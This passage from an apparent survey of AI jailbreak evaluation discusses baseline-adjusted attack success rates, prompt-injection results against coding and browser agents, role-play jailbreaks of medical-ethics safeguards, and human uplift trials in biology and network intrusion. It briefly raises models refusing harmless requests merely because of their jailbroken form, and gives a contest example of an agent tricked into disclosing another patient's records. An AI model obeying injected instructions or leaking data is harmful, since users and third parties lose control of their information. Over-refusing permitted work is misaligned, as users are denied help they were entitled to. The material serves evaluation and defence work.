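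Chance accounts for some of the difference between hazards. Each hazard's baseline comes from 24 seeds and eight systems, or 192 responses, so the 1.56% for Violent Crimes is just 3 unsafe responses. One more would have lowered that gap by half a point. The 20.31% for Sexual Content is 39 responses, and its standard error would be about 2.9 points if all 192 were independent. The gap of −2.64 points is smaller than that, so the true gap could easily be zero. The real uncertainty is probably larger still, because the eight systems answered the same 24 requests. Subtraction also exaggerates the contrast between hazards, since a baseline that happens to come out too high makes the gap too small. The gaps of 14 and 15 points are much too large to explain this way.

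Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is the smallest sample in their pipeline and the easiest to enlarge. The judge adds further doubt because it flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe during calibration. For these reasons, MLCommons has not published individual systems' gaps by hazard.

The baseline also depends on the seeds. The team preferred requests that most of its twelve screening systems had answered safely, which lowers the baseline and leaves more room for a gap. If it had chosen only requests that every system refused, the baseline would have been close to zero and the gap close to the raw rate. The 15-point gap for Violent Crimes therefore applies to these 24 requests and not to violent crime in general.

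### When a jailbreak makes a system safer

Three of the five large systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps: they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. GPT-OSS 120B had a small positive gap of 3.3 points. The gaps for the three smaller systems, each with at most 31 billion parameters, averaged about 21 points. If all eight systems count equally towards the mean gap of 7.57, the five large ones must average roughly zero, and the smaller ones account for nearly all of the mean. The gap for one of the smaller systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, may be inflated because the team also used that model to generate the prompts for one attack and to choose attack settings.

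Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps and say that their data cannot tell them apart:

- The system may have failed to decode or follow the rewritten request, and so responded harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety.
- It may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused on that ground, whatever the request was. It might then refuse harmless requests in the same form too.
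- The judge may have missed harmful content in an encoded or otherwise unusual response.
- The system may really be robust.

These explanations imply different risks. If a system is safe because it can't read an encoded request, a more capable successor could be more vulnerable. If it reacts to the form of the jailbreak, the attacker's best move is to ask plainly. MLCommons is considering separate tests for refusals triggered by a prompt's form and by its content, which would help tell the explanations apart. The obvious check would be to send harmless requests in jailbroken form and see whether the system refuses them.

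A negative gap means that the particular attacks tested did worse than the plain request. The best available attacker can't do worse, because it can always send the plain request itself. Lee's definition counts anything below the baseline as zero for a similar reason. For a benchmark average, however, it is better to keep the negative values, since setting them to zero would inflate the result, as it probably did for Avsian and Heck's leakage scores.

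A negative difference also appears in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which tested direct requests and four families of attack on seven small open models, with 50 prompts of each kind. Its main measure counts both fully and partly harmful responses. Mistral-7B, an older model, complied with 46% of direct requests but only 36% of prompts that tried to override its instructions, a difference of −10 points. With samples this small, the standard error of the difference is also about 10 points, so the result could be due to chance. Across all seven models, the override attack scored 8.0% and direct requests scored 7.7%, which suggests that the attack had almost no effect.

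Subtraction reverses the ranking of two models in the same data. Prompts that disguised the request succeeded 72% of the time on Mistral-7B and 60% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, so Mistral-7B is more vulnerable by raw rate. But Mistral-7B complied with 46% of the direct requests and Llama-3.1-8B with none, so the disguise added 26 points for Mistral-7B and 60 for Llama-3.1-8B. The normalised figure is also higher for Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.60 compared with 0.48. The disguise defeated more of Llama's safeguards, and Mistral had fewer to defeat. Anyone choosing which model to deploy would presumably still prefer Llama, because it produced fewer harmful responses both with and without the attack.

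### Why the gap fell between releases

The Resilience Gap first appeared in version 0.5 of the benchmark in October 2025, where it was much larger.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 39 | 8 |
| Seeds | 1,200 | 264 |
| Unsafe without attack | 20.11% | 11.08% |
| Unsafe under attack | 39.93% | 18.65% |
| Resilience Gap (points) | 19.81 | 7.57 |
| (P − G)/(1 − G) | 0.248 | 0.085 |
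| Violent Crimes, unsafe without attack | 24.82% | 1.56% |
| Violent Crimes, Resilience Gap (points) | 19.33 | 15.11 |

Maple and colleagues warn against concluding from the two releases that AI systems became far more resistant to jailbreaks in a year, because the releases used different systems, seeds, attacks and judges. Goel and colleagues took as many text systems as they could run from a list of the top 100 open models. Systems in the later release were selected by number of downloads, with no more than one per company in each size class. The three smaller systems in that release had a mean gap of about 21 points, close to the old overall figure, so large systems with gaps near zero may explain most of the fall.

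The Violent Crimes rows show how much a baseline can change when the test changes. In the first release, about a quarter of the responses to plain requests in that category were unsafe, compared with 3 in 192 in the second. Newer systems may refuse more, but the second release also used a different judge and new seeds from a procedure that favoured requests most systems answer safely. Subtracting a baseline removes what the conditions with and without an attack have in common within one test, but it doesn't correct for differences between tests.

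Averaging over attacks can also hide negative gaps, where a system gets a higher safety score under attack than without one. When Goel and colleagues pooled all the attacks, none of the 39 text systems in version 0.5 had a negative gap. Taken separately, every attack except one produced a negative gap for at least one system.

### The same difference under other names

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models*, call the difference "ASR gain". In late 2025 they tested seven models on eight topics in medical ethics, including organ trading, commercial surrogacy and concealing a positive HIV test. The models nearly always declined direct questions or warned against the practice, so the baseline was close to 0%. The researchers then held conversations of at least two turns in which the questioner played a role, such as a police officer investigating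 the organ trade. In these conversations, 138 of 168 responses were harmful, an ASR of 82.1% and a gain of more than 80 percentage points. The ASR for individual models ranged from 38% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 100% for four of the others.

The baseline is near zero, so the gain is almost equal to the raw rate. Measuring the baseline was still useful because it rules out the possibility that the models would have answered without the attack. The attack condition added a role, a scenario and more turns of conversation all at once, so the comparison can't show which part worked, and it is less closely matched than one that sends the same single message with and without a jailbreak.

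The idea also appears in research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a model give the wrong answer, often an image with changes too small for people to notice. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (a different survey from the *SoK* on privacy attacks), Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) object that the raw success rate "rewards attacking already poorly performing models". If a classifier mislabels a quarter of ordinary images, an attacker who changes nothing has a success rate of about 25%. They therefore define a second game in which the defender receives ordinary, or benign, images, and use the error rate in that game as a lower bound for attack performance.

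The correction is largest for models with built-in defences, which may make more mistakes on ordinary images. One defended classifier in the survey misclassified 47.08% of ordinary images and 74.34% of attacked ones, so errors the classifier makes without an attack account for nearly two-thirds of the attack's apparent success.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum do not use a plain difference. With P as the error rate under attack and G as the error rate on benign images, their score is

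P² − G² = (P − G)(P + G).

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's score, like the plain difference, is negative when the attack does worse than benign images. But its extra factor, P + G, gives more weight to the same gain when both rates are high. An attack that raises the error rate from 0% to 20% scores 0.04, while one that raises it from 70% to 90% scores 0.32, eight times as much. Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider their score fairer than the plain difference, but they set out to remove the reward for attacking poor models, and this weighting partly restores it. The normalised advantage has the same tendency in a milder form, giving the two attacks 0.20 and 0.67, while the plain difference gives both 0.20.

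## The case for reporting raw success rates

One reason not to subtract a baseline is that someone may still choose Llama-3.1-8B over Mistral-7B because Llama gives fewer harmful responses. Maple and colleagues built their benchmark around the Resilience Gap, but they also report the attack success rate (ASR) because it is widely used, easy to interpret and comparable with earlier work.

### Harm is the same whatever caused it

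Suppose system X gives unsafe responses to 40% of harmful requests as written and to 45% of the same requests under attack. The figures for system Y are 1% and 20%.

| System | Without attack, G | Under attack, P | P − G | (P − G)/(1 − G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 45% | 5 points | 0.08 |
| Y | 1% | 20% | 19 points | 0.19 |

X has the smaller gap by either formula, so it looks more resistant to attack. But under attack Y gives fewer than half as many unsafe responses as X, and without an attack it gives one-fortieth as many. If a share a of harmful requests comes with a jailbreak, the overall unsafe rate is

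G + a(P − G).

The rate of harm rises from 40% to 45% for X and from 1% to 20% for Y as attacks become more common, so Y is safer however common they are. The gap between a system's lowest and highest rates shows only how fast harm grows. Someone choosing between the two systems needs to know the total harm.

Small rates also matter when a system has many users. At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, ten million requests produce 10,000 unsafe responses, and the harm to people is the same whether or not a jailbreak was involved.

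That multiplication is valid only if the ten million requests resemble the ones in the test. If one request in a thousand is an attack of the kind tested and the rest are harmless, the expected number of successful attacks falls from 10,000 to 10. Developers often pick difficult test cases on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the error rates on its benchmark of challenging prompts do not represent average traffic. A raw rate is therefore better for ranking systems on the same test than for predicting how much harm they will do.

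Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a real case in which users would attribute harm to the wrong model. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 as a coding agent against an automated attacker that used prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads while it works. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 56.87% of the attempts succeeded. All the successes came through answers from Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

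An engineer needs that breakdown to find the fault. A customer cares about the overall rate, because leaked files do the same harm whichever model answered. That rate fell to 12.80% when Anthropic turned on an extra filter that inspects what the agent reads.

### When the baseline is close to zero

Random guessing succeeds so rarely on open-ended harmful requests that subtracting its success rate doesn't matter. Some testers also use checks that are nearly impossible to pass by luck. In an internal test at Anthropic, an automated attacker has up to 400 calls to get a model's help with a cyberattack in a sealed environment. A program then checks whether the attack achieved its goal, which random text would essentially never do.

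With prompt injection, the unattacked baseline is usually close to zero too. An agent asked to summarise an inbox is unlikely to forward a month of messages to a stranger unless an email contains an instruction to do so. The raw success rate is therefore almost equal to the advantage over either baseline.

Jailbreaks are different because a system may comply with the plain request. When Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 plain harmful requests without a system prompt or its production safeguards, 5.33% of the responses failed a deliberately strict test of harmlessness. A jailbreak with an attack success rate of 6% on the same requests would have raised that figure by less than one percentage point.

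### One success as the finding

Red teamers often want to know whether an attack exists at all. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) illustrates this with a conversation in which a user gets an AI assistant to look up and disclose another patient's medical records. That attack worked, regardless of how often random guessing would succeed. The hospital would have to fix the problem whether the attacker needed one attempt or a thousand, and other people could copy the attack.

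A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, warned that 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for attackers like the ones who tried.

The medical records example comes from a public contest that the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Participants chatted with anonymised AI agents, many with simulated tools, and tried to make them misbehave in 44 specified ways, such as revealing secrets and taking forbidden actions. Gray Swan (2025) counted about 62,000 successful breaks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models.

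Participants broke every model on every behaviour. As an existence proof, then, the contest gave the same result for all 22 models, and only the rates could separate them. Gray Swan calculated each model's ASR as total breaks divided by total chats:

| Model | Breaks | Chats | ASR | Chats per break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% | 41 |
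| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% | 15 |

These models are now old, but the method is still a good example of raw reporting. Gray Swan did not report how often agents failed when nobody was trying to trick them. That hardly matters for injected instructions, but one category covered giving out information against the agent's instructions, such as doing all of a student's homework. Some agents might do that for anyone who asks, so part of the difference between 1.47% and 6.49% could come from how the models respond to plain requests.

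### What developers publish

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, increasingly show how attackers' success grows with the number of attempts. Anthropic gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 1, 10 or 15 attempts on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, which uses attacks that had already worked well across several models. The probabilities are 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, and 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against the older Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

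Anthropic also runs attackers that adapt to the system, and reports the results with and without safeguards. In a browser test with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards and none did with them. This comparison measures the effect of the safeguards but not the effect of the attack, since the attacker is present both times. Anthropic tests plain harmful requests separately, with different prompts, so a reader can't subtract one result from the other.

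For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports the defender's success rate rather than the attacker's. Given a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests without the safeguards it uses in production, and published no matching rate for the same requests without an attack. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

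Reporting how often the defender succeeds can make a large improvement look small. Robustness to injected instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a gain of less than four percentage points. But the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, so attackers making the same number of attempts would succeed about one-eighteenth as often.

Google published less, at least in spring 2026. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents from that period and found no prompt-injection rate for Google's Gemini 3 models, with or without safeguards. Gray Swan's benchmark partly fills the gap. In the results Anthropic published in September, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust non-Anthropic model, with an ASR of 9.2% in 15 attempts.

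| Results | How attempts count | Same attacks with and without safeguards | Same requests without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent contest (Gray Swan) | All chats pooled | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Per attempt, and at least one success in several | Yes, for adaptive attacks | No |
| GPT-6 Astra jailbreak tests (OpenAI) | Fixed prompts, and all n attempts resisted | No, without production safeguards only | No |
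| Gemini 3 (VentureBeat) | No prompt-injection rate | No | No |
| Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 (Maple and colleagues) | One response per prompt | No | Yes |

### Grades based on the rate under attack

MLCommons publishes a difference, but it grades systems on how often they are unsafe. Maple and colleagues divide a system's unsafe rate by that of a reference system, the second-best of the smaller systems on plain requests. A ratio of up to 0.5 is "Very Good", one between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", one from 1.5 to just under 3 is "Fair", and one of 3 or more is "Poor". The top grade, "Excellent", doesn't depend on the reference system and requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%. Each system gets one grade for plain requests and another for requests under attack.

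If the reference rate were 10% in both conditions, Y would be "Very Good" on plain requests and "Fair" under attack, while X would be "Poor" on both. Y is therefore the safer system by these grades, as it is by the raw rates. But the grades also depend on the reference rate. If it were 40%, X would be "Good" under attack despite giving unsafe responses to 45% of requests. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't become easier to meet when other systems are less safe.

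The 0.1% threshold is hard to check with a small test. The benchmark has 264 plain requests, so a single unsafe response gives a rate of 0.38% and rules out the top grade for ordinary safety. Even a perfect score is weak evidence, since a system with a true unsafe rate of 1% would have about a 7% chance of answering all 264 safely. A tester would need about 3,000 independent responses, none of them unsafe, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

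### Time and effort to find a break

Some testers report how much work an attacker needs. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company, to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyber misuse. Trajectory Labs' testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful tasks) and no working exploit using Fable 5.1 alone.

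The hours needed to break a system are easier to relate to a real attacker than the percentage of prompts that succeed, because a criminal who needs one working exploit doesn't care how many prompts fail first. Measuring effort also avoids having to subtract the rate at which the system complies without an attack, since a system that complies with the plain request takes no effort to break.

But 74 hours without a success gives only a loose lower bound on the time needed to break the system. If breaks came at random at a constant rate, the result would rule out, with 95% confidence, an average wait of less than about 25 hours. Real testers learn as they go, and a more skilled team might be much faster. The number of hours therefore means little unless we know the testers' skill, their tools and what they already knew about the system. The same is true of the number of chats per break in the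 agent contest, because participants could reuse what they had learned from earlier successes.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a break. Anthropic reviewed 11 candidates reported by Trajectory Labs and found that one was permitted defensive work and six had produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got an exploit only with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided, though it does not present this as a measured result. The significance of these four successes therefore depends on how they compare with what less capable models can do alone.

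Anthropic judges a jailbreak's severity by four criteria: how much capability it adds to what the attacker already has, how many tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. An attack success rate measures none of these directly. A jailbreak that works on 2% of tries could be more serious than one that works on 50%, if the first helps with many dangerous tasks and the second produces only information that a search engine would find.

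### Failures that would have happened anyway

The main objection to the raw rate is that it counts failures that would have happened anyway as successes for the attack. X is unsafe on 45% of requests under attack, but the attack accounts for a net 5 points of that. A developer who attributed the full 45% to jailbreaks might build a perfect jailbreak filter and still have a system that was unsafe on 40% of requests. The same filter would reduce Y's rate from 20% to 1%.

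Defenders of the raw rate can accept all this and still use the rate to choose between systems, because the argument from harm doesn't depend on what caused the failures. But they can't use the rate alone to show that an attack works or that a defence against jailbreaks is needed. The objection is weak for prompt injection, provided the unattacked baseline is near zero.

Checking that usually takes little effort. In the agent contest, ten plain requests for each of the 44 behaviours on each of the 22 models would have taken 9,680 chats, about half a percent of the number participants used to attack the models.

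## The case for comparing with what an attacker could do without the model

A jailbreak can defeat every refusal without helping the attacker. Suppose a system rejects all plain requests about a poison but, when jailbroken, outputs a page from a standard toxicology textbook. The attack success rate is 100% and the unattacked baseline is zero, so the advantage is 1, normalised or not. But the attacker could have read the same page in a library. Some evaluators would therefore set the baseline at what the same person could achieve by other means, such as a search engine, a textbook or a less capable model without safeguards.

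### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference marginal risk, the additional risk that a technology creates relative to existing technologies or another reference point. The paper is about models whose weights anyone can download, so the developer can't monitor their use or withdraw access.

Kapoor and colleagues propose a framework with six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that already exists, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence that the model adds to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Of seven published analyses of misuse, six were incomplete by this standard. Kapoor and colleagues conclude only that those analyses had not shown an increase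 in risk, not that the dangers were imaginary.

A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a pathogen adds little risk. A model fine-tuned on pictures of a particular person adds more, because although people could already make fake sexual images with Photoshop, the model lets someone with no skill make them. The estimate of added risk also depends on the reference point. Comparing an open model with a closed model whose safeguards attackers sometimes get past will usually give a smaller estimate than comparing it with no model at all.

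In the notation used so far, P is the share of people attempting a harmful task who succeed with the model, G is the share who succeed without it, and P − G is the uplift. A tester can't calculate P or G from a list of prompts and responses, because both depend on whether people complete the task.

### How an uplift trial works

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest one in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet-only group.

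Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that mimic the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill and motivation, so a difference in success too large to be chance must come from access to the models. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial estimates roughly what an attacker would gain after getting past them.

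Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with the models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

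Partial progress gave more information. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger share of participants reached the step in the group with models than in the group without. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial did not establish one.

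### Biology on a screen and attacks on a network

Uplift was much clearer for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and coding problems relevant to biosecurity. They randomly assigned 47 of them to work with or without language models, while the other ten alternated between the two conditions. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and just over 17% with them, or about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure and its interval, 2.63 to 6.87, are odds ratios.

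A likely reason the two biology studies' results differ is that answering a question about cell culture doesn't require keeping cells alive. Both studies used models from mid-2025, so newer models can't explain the difference. Participants in both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On the screen-based tasks, the models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so a novice could often have scored higher by copying the model's answer.

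The harm from cyberattacks happens on computers. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people spent eight hours trying to break into a test network. The researchers matched them in pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair a coding agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent reached the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without any language model. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 76 points, ignoring the pairing.

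| Trial | Success means | Without model, G | With model, P | P − G | (P − G)/(1 − G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 153 people | Completing three laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | −0.01 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 57 people | Answering correctly on screen | about 5% | about 17% | 12 points | 0.13 |
| Yu and colleagues, 40 people | Reaching the internal network | 15% | 65% | 50 points | 0.59 |

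The success rate rose by similar factors in the last two trials, 3.4 and 4.3, but the rise in percentage points was four times as large in the second. Reports of uplift often give only the factor. For example, Anthropic reported factors of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 from a 2025 trial with eight to ten people per condition. A factor of 2.53 could mean a rise from 1% to 2.5% or from 30% to 76%, which would imply very different levels of danger.

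### Expert-level answers without uplift

A model can give excellent instructions without measurably improving what people manage with a search engine. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). They had 527 non-experts write attack plans for a fictional scenario, and 67 specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. One group used only a search engine, another used the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan with the search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.

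Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the third group's scores could have improved on the second day just because it had four more hours. Requiring an improvement in new plans as well protects against crediting the model with the effect of that extra time.

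Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones. Material uplift appeared only in the radiological field, although a raw measure of harmful quality would have rated the two fields as equally dangerous. The model also gave some expert-level instruction in the biological and nuclear fields without producing material uplift in either. The specialists were judging plans that nobody carried out, so their estimates are weaker evidence of real danger than the laboratory results.

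### When the alternative is another model

If attackers can already use a capable model, a new system should be compared with that model rather than with a search engine. Suppose a developer repeated the network trial with a new system and 70% of participants reached the internal network. The uplift would be 55 percentage points over the group without a language model, but 5 points over participants given DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 65% of whom reached the network.

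The first number is useful for estimating how much language models as a whole have helped attackers, and the second for estimating how much this release would add. The second is closer to what Anthropic needed to know about the four exploits that Trajectory Labs obtained by combining Claude Fable 5.1 with a weaker model.

Trials with people are too slow to run for every attack, but a weaker model can replace the human attacker. The tester records what the weaker model can answer before and after it queries the stronger one.

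### Measuring what an answer adds to an attacker's beliefs

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) builds a measure on this comparison. It distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants to make the system produce a forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants to learn the answer to a harmful question, and may get it from individually harmless responses.

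Let p be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer before consulting the system, called its prior, and let p′ be the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

leakage = p′ × log(p′ / p).

The logarithm measures the proportional growth in the adversary's confidence. On its own, it gives the same value for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply it by p′, which keeps the result small when the adversary is still almost certainly wrong. The values below use natural logarithms.

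| Before, p | After, p′ | p′ − p | log(p′ / p) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 2.20 | 0.02 |

The adversary ends up equally confident in the second and third rows, but the leakage is about eleven times smaller in the row where the adversary already knew most of the answer.

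Of the measures discussed so far, leakage is the closest counterpart of cryptographic advantage for free text. Goldwasser and Micali's semantic security compares an adversary who sees the ciphertext with one who does not, and leakage compares the same adversary before and after reading the system's answers. The baseline is the adversary's prior knowledge, as in privacy games. It can be substantial for an adversary who has studied chemistry, even when random guessing would almost never succeed.

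The general definition handles questions with many acceptable answers by adding up p′ × log(p′ / p) over every answer that would give the adversary the forbidden knowledge. That sum can't yet be calculated for free text, because it would require a probability for every wording of every working recipe, and nobody can list them all. Glukhov and colleagues therefore used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, where they could read off the adversary's probability for each option.

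In the evaluation, a small open model played the adversary and questioned a larger model protected by a safety filter. One attack asked only for innocuous-looking pieces of information, and the other used a conventional jailbreak. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as the adversary, the innocuous-looking questions produced mean leakage of 0.59 on biology and 0.38 on chemistry, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 for the jailbreak. A judge looking for forbidden outputs could have scored the innocuous-looking questions as a complete failure, even though they leaked more information.

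Each score applies only to the pair of models tested. With a Mistral model as the adversary, leakage from the innocuous questions was 0.95 on biology, compared with 0.59 for Llama. An adversary that already knows the subject has less to learn, and one that reasons poorly may fail to use what it is told, so a low score for one adversary doesn't show that the system is safe against another.

Average leakage can also be positive when the adversary has learned nothing overall. Suppose irrelevant text moves the adversary's probability for the correct answer from 0.25 to 0.45 on half the questions and from 0.25 to 0.05 on the other half. The average probability is still 0.25, but the average leakage is about 0.09, because gains raise the score more than equal losses lower it. Much the same problem arose in Avsian and Heck's secret-word game, where unrelated words scored above zero. A tester can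 measure the effect by giving the adversary answers to unrelated questions.

Limiting leakage makes the model less useful to ordinary users. One defence that Glukhov and colleagues analyse returns the model's answer with a fixed probability and a blank otherwise. If the answer to an input could leak up to 2 units and the designer allows 0.5 on average, the system can answer only a quarter of the time, so legitimate users get only a quarter of the usual benefit on those inputs.

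### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

An attacker gains little from a jailbreak that makes the model comply but also makes it much less capable. The 2024 benchmark paper StrongREJECT gave early evidence of this loss when it found that applying jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions lowered models' scores. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the loss systematically in *The Jailbreak Tax*.

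The difficulty is that checking a bomb recipe requires an expert and, ideally, a bomb. Nikolić and colleagues avoided it by making models refuse harmless questions whose answers are known, mainly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They did this with instructions or extra training, or by rewording the sums so that they seemed to concern bombs or drugs. Then they jailbroke the models and checked the answers. If B is the original model's accuracy and J is the accuracy of the jailbroken answers, leaving out refusals, then

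jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B.

Some attacks barely reduced the model's accuracy, while one that uses a second model to rewrite the prompt reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school math problems, and a reduction of about that size would leave it solving roughly 8%. How often an attack got past refusals did not predict how much it reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, attacks that got an answer more than 99% of the time still reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

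The jailbreak tax does not correct for guessing. Llama 3.1 70B originally scored 79.2% on four-option biology questions. If a jailbreak reduced it to random guessing, it would still score about 25%, so the tax would be only 68% even though the model had lost all its ability to answer the questions.

Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of scientific questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, compared with 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort. Under the strongest attack on deployed safeguards, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between small and large Llama models. Capability may help only above some level, or the two studies' results may differ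 because they used different attacks.

The jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets of questions, so an attacker who could freely use the weaker model would still have gained by jailbreaking the stronger one. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that a system is safe. Tasks with many steps may be an exception, since a preliminary test of agentic work showed a mean capability loss of 40%.

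### Slow trials and moving baselines

Uplift trials take so long that their results can be out of date by the time they are published. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and they caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. The Amazon study invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants, and specialists scored each plan four to six times. No developer could run such a trial for every jailbreak or update. A leakage test or a jailbreak-tax test runs in hours, but it measures how much information a model contains or passes on rather than what a person can do with the model.

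Keeping AI out of the control condition is also getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants can use chatbots after hours. Some trials therefore restrict the control group to "2023 level online resources". In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, though excluding them did not change the conclusions.

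A control limited to the tools available in 2023 excludes help from later models, but it no longer describes a real attacker's alternatives. Updating the control can hide gradual gains. If a developer compares each release with the previous one and worries only about gains of 10 percentage points or more, it could approve five releases in a row that each add 5 points. The share of people able to do the task would have risen by 25 points without any release causing concern, although the raw success rate would show the increase. A developer could guard against this by keeping one fixed control alongside the current one.

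### Large gains for a few people

An average can obscure large gains among the few people who matter most. Suppose 2% of novices would certainly fail without a model and certainly succeed with it, while the model makes no difference to the rest. The average uplift would be 2 percentage points, which none of these trials could detect. A group of 77 would include one or two such people on average, and about one time in five it would include none. But if thousands of people wanted to do harm, 2% of them would be a serious threat.

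Hong and colleagues found no group that benefited unusually, but only the cell culture task had enough successes for them to check. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers plan for enough statistical power to detect differences between people. Detecting these differences requires much larger samples than estimating an average effect, and the trials are already expensive.

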